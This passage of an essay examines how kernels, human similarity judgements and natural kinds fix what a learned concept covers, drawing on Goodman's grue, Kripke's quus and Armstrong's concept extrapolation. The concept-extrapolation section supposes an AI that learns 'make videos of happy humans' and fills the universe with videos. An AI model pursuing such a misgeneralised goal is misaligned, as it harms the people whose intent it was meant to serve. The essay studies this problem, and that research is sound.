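If several measurements lie on a straight line, the next one can fall anywhere and still lie on some curve through the earlier ones. Goodman concludes that the future will certainly be like the past, but that this doesn't tell us in what way. His best-known example is the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone observes it before a fixed future time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first seen after t.

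Let c be +1 for a green thing and −1 for a blue one, and let τ be +1 for things first seen before t and −1 for the rest. Grue is then the product g = cτ. Now take the kernel

K(x, x′) = αcc′ + βgg′

and train on one green thing and one blue thing seen before t, with labels +1 and −1. The output for a green thing first seen after t is (α − β)/(α + β). With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 it is 0.8, so the machine has learned "green". With the weights exchanged it is −0.8, and the machine has learned "grue". Colour and grueness agree throughout training and conflict afterwards, just like the word and the expression in the photographs of faces.

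Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on the starting vocabulary. The usual definition of grue mentions a date, but since c = gτ, people who started with grue and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention the date to define green. The preference for low-degree functions that Abbe and colleagues studied depends on the inputs in the same way. If the inputs are c and τ, green has degree 1 and grue has degree 2. If the inputs are g and τ, the degrees are swapped, and a network with that preference would learn grue.

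The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that people can check whether a thing is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue, and this difference does not depend on vocabulary. A sensor for grue would likewise need a clock. This is a good reason to expect that a network trained on undated photographs will not learn grue. The difference does not help with the unsmiling face marked HAPPY, because a camera records the word and the expression equally well.

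Goodman's answer was that people extend words that have served them in past predictions, and he called such words entrenched. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* suggests that judgements of similarity may be based on the practice of prediction, rather than the other way round. Pretraining gives a network something comparable to entrenchment, and in the dog-and-cat experiment of Lim and colleagues, pretraining weakened the reliance on colour. But entrenchment reflects what a learner has done before, and a long-standing habit can still be wrong.

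### An arbitrary choice of parameters

Some of the choices that fix a network's kernel have nothing to do with the subject matter. Suppose the predictor f = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ starts with both parameters at zero and is trained on a single case, (1, 1), with the label 1. Both parameters receive the same gradient and stop at ½, so the output for (1, 0) is ½. If we write p₂ as 3q₂ and train q₂ instead of p₂, the kernel changes from x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ to x₁x₁′ + 9x₂x₂′. The training case then has similarity 10 to itself and 1 to (1, 0), so the output for (1, 0) is 1/10.

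The available functions are the same in both versions, and so is the evidence. The change has the same effect as recording x₂ in feet instead of yards. Mixing the parameters can even change the sign of the output:

| Parameters | Kernel | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ and p₂ | x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| p₁ and q₂, with p₂ = 3q₂ | x₁x₁′ + 9x₂x₂′ | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| q₁ and q₂, with p₁ = q₁ + q₂ and p₂ = −q₁ − 2q₂ | (x₁ − x₂)(x₁′ − x₂′) + (x₁ − 2x₂)(x₁′ − 2x₂′) | −1 | 2 |

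All three predictors give exactly 1 for the training case, but a suitable change of parameters can make the output for (1, 0) any number. Nobody would accept that whether a person is happy depends on how a programmer wrote down the parameters, so a kernel can't settle what a concept covers merely because training produced it. The choice of optimizer raises the same difficulty, and so do the kernels that extend the same three labels to OR or to XOR. A network's similarity can also connect things that seem unrelated, as in subliminal learning, where it connects lists of numbers with a liking for wolves.

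Natural gradient descent removes the dependence on the choice of parameters. It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the outputs, averaged over some set of inputs, so replacing p₂ by 3q₂ makes no difference. However, the result now depends on that set of inputs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and average zero. If they have the same standard deviation, the output for (1, 0) is ½, and if the standard deviation of x₁ is three times that of x₂, the output is 1/10. This is some progress because the spread of the inputs is a fact about the data rather than the notation, though it is still not a fact about what the label means.

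### Similarity in human categorization

People's categories may work in a similar way. According to exemplar theories in psychology, a person stores individual examples of a category and classifies a new item by its similarity to them. In Robert Nosofsky's 1986 generalized context model, similarity falls exponentially with distance, and each dimension has an attention weight. The probability of choosing a category is the item's total similarity to that category's examples, divided by its total similarity to the examples of all categories.

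If we code the word and the expression in the photographs of faces as ±1 and give them attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the unsmiling face marked HAPPY lies at a weighted distance of 0.4 from the "happy" example and 1.6 from the "sad" one. Its similarities to them are 0.67 and 0.20, so the model predicts that people will answer "happy" 77% of the time. Swapping the weights reduces this to 23%. Nosofsky found that attention weights differed between tasks, and that people tended to give more weight to the dimensions that helped with the task. Recursive feature machines adjust their table M in much the same way.

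Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann made the link with kernels explicit in *Generalization and similarity in exemplar models of categorization* (2008). They show that Nosofsky's model is closely related to kernel logistic regression, a kernel machine that predicts probabilities. They also point out that kernel methods usually limit the size of the weights, so generalization depends on this limit as well as on similarity.

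People's similarity judgements, however, are less stable than a kernel. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argued in *Respects for similarity* (1993) that comparing two things helps to determine the respects in which they seem similar. In one demonstration, people tended to describe an ambiguous drawing as having three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged figure, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. The order of comparison can also matter. Amos Tversky found that people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, whereas a kernel has to be symmetric.

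Neither finding rules out a kernel account of learning. The context can be part of the input, so a pilot's question and a passenger's question about the same two bags are different inputs with different similarities. Even with a symmetric kernel, training on one input can affect a second input more than training on the second affects the first. For example, x could have similarity 1 to itself, x′ similarity 4 to itself, and the two similarity 1 to each other. Training on x that raises its output by 1 then also raises the output on x′ by 1, but training on x′ that raises its output by 1 raises the output on x by only ¼.

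Tversky replaced distance with a formula that adds the weights of shared features and subtracts the weights of features that only one item has. This makes similarity precise and lets it vary with context, so Goodman was too quick to deny that it could be a scientific notion. But the blog post *Similarity* (2010) correctly objects that Tversky's measure contains only what its user puts into it. The measure can describe which features people find important, but it can't show that people are right to find them important.

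### Dispositions and correctness

The main reason to deny that a network's kernel determines what a concept covers is that, if it did, the network could never be wrong about a case outside its training data, and two networks that disagreed about the same photograph would both be right. The kernel describes how the network is disposed to label cases, which doesn't determine how it ought to label them.

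Saul Kripke makes a similar argument about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defines "quus" as the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 has given answers that fit both "plus" and "quus". Kripke asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57, given what the person meant all along. He rejects the answer that the person is disposed to say 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

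A network with one parameter p and one feature, trained on sums of numbers below 57, can have either disposition. Training sets p to 1 whether the feature is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ quus x₂, but given 68 and 57, the first network outputs 125 and the second outputs 5. Both networks fit every training example, and nothing inside the second shows that its output is a mistake.

Defenders of a dispositional account can reply that the argument applies equally to people, whose judgements also come from a physical system, and few philosophers conclude that "plus" has no definite meaning. Kripke's own solution was to appeal to a community whose members check one another's answers. People can also check a network's answers, and if they label the unsmiling face "sad", the correction becomes a training example.

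This reply works, but it gives the authority to the people who make the corrections. The kernel then determines how far each correction spreads. In the two-attribute example, labelling the face marked HAPPY as "sad" gave a firm answer for a smiling face marked SAD under one kernel and a very weak one under another. A good kernel carries a correction to the cases where people would have made the same correction, but the kernel cannot determine what people would have said.

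### Natural kinds

W. V. Quine trusted similarity more, because he thought the world had shaped it. In a 1970 essay, he argued that people are born with a sense of similarity, and that natural selection has presumably favoured one that leads to successful predictions. This sense changes as a person grows up, and science eventually replaces it with better standards. In a passage that the blog *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine compares nature to a machine whose workings science uncovers, and measures the similarity of two things by how well one could replace the other in it. Such a similarity picks out natural kinds, such as gold or water. The blog's author adds that people probably inherit a disposition to form measures of similarity, not the measures themselves. An architecture that learns its kernel fits that description better than one with a fixed kernel.

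Training on prediction could play the role of natural selection for a network. If it does, networks of different designs should arrive at similar kernels, and there is some evidence that they do. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues describe each model by how similar its internal activity is on different inputs. They found that as models become more capable, these similarities agree more closely, even between models of images and models of text. They propose that the models are converging on a shared representation of reality. The agreement between images and text was still low, about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Models trained on material from the internet might also agree because they have learned the same human habits, although that would not be a drawback for a concept like happiness.

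Earlier attempts to derive a similarity from nature alone have failed. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists tried to classify organisms by feeding measurements into a computer, without any theory of which traits mattered. According to *Similarity*, the groups changed when the researchers summarized the measurements differently. The researchers also had to choose how similar two organisms must be to belong to the same group. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, but other biologists chose 90%, 95% or 99%.

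Even a complete theory of nature may offer several sets of kinds. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts Quine's view with Goodman's view that kinds are relevant to one purpose or another. Biologists may classify organisms by form and function or by evolutionary history. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than like a robin but is more closely related to the robin. Hacking adds that facts about nature can make a kind relevant, and that Goodman may have overstated his case.

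Quine's account is a good explanation of why people and networks learn "green" and not "grue", since a learner that expected emeralds to change colour at arbitrary dates would usually be wrong. It does not help when two real properties have occurred together in all the examples. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) mentions a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting chest drains, which are a treatment for the condition. A network that detects either has learned something true about the world, and the drain is the wrong one because the doctors wanted a diagnosis. Selection helps even less with the face with the conflicting word, because a learner that never meets such a face is not harmed by either answer.

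### Concept extrapolation

If the examples fit several extensions of a concept, a system could list them and ask which one people meant. Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI defends this approach in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He imagines an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy humans. The videos fit both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans", and the second goal could lead a powerful system to fill the universe with videos. He thinks the system should produce both candidates before it acts.

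Franklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are common because most concepts refer to collections of features that happen to occur together, and the features can stop occurring together when the world changes. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. An AI police officer with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Franklin and colleagues make an exception for mathematical concepts. This exception is reasonable for a concept with a written definition, but a learner that has only seen examples of addition can still learn quus, a function that matches addition on those examples and differs from it elsewhere.

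The number of possible extensions is huge, so Armstrong suggests using unlabelled data to narrow them down. In his example, the labelled images show either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also be used to classify the images. If the unlabelled images include a 0 above a 1, the candidates worth considering are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the candidates are different.

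For a linear predictor, the number of questions the system has to ask equals the rank gap that Guo and colleagues proposed as a warning sign. Suppose each image has 100 parts, coded as +1 or −1, which all agree in every labelled image. The labelled inputs then have rank 1. If the parts can vary independently in the new images, the rank rises to 100, and people must answer 99 well-chosen questions to settle all the outputs. If only whole digits vary, the rank rises to 2 and one answer is enough. The photographs of faces also need only one answer, because the existing labels require the weights for word and expression to add up to 1, and labelling the odd face −1 then sets them to 0 and 1 respectively.

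In very large networks, where nearly every new input raises the rank, this method would lead to a question about every photograph. The system needs a measure of similarity to decide which differences are too small to ask about. Daniel Filan raises a version of this problem in his interview with Armstrong. The Bitcoin blockchain grows almost every day, so any goal could in principle reverse once the chain reaches some new length. Armstrong answers that a system should ignore "grue"-like candidates unless there is evidence for a reversal, and admits that human judgement decides which changes are relevant.

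As Goodman would object, this assumes what needed explaining. But concept extrapolation can work with a less accurate similarity than a kernel machine needs. A kernel machine goes wrong if its similarity ranks the wrong extension first, whereas a system that asks which extension is meant only needs the right one somewhere on its list. Armstrong believes, but has not proved, that this is achievable for the happy humans, because a system with a good model of the world could connect the videos with real people much more easily than with share prices or the moons of Jupiter.

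When nobody is available to ask, the system could act on several candidates at once, for instance by maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Suppose making one person happy takes the same resources as making 1,000 videos. A system that added up happy people and videos would make only videos, while one that added their logarithms would spend half its resources on each. People would then get half of what they wanted, along with many useless videos. The method fails if one candidate is the reverse of another, such as a high bank balance and a low one, because every gain for one is a loss for the other. Armstrong calls it a placeholder, not a full solution.

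Asking people works best when they already know the answer, as they do for the unsmiling face. But some concepts have more than one successor. Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which began as what feels hot or cold and now has one successor in physics and another in the study of sensation. If an AI asked people which of the two they had meant all along, their answer would partly be a new decision. Doctors made such a decision when they began to define death by the state of the brain instead of the heart, and Franklin and colleagues expect doctors would have to make another if it became possible to reconstruct a brain.
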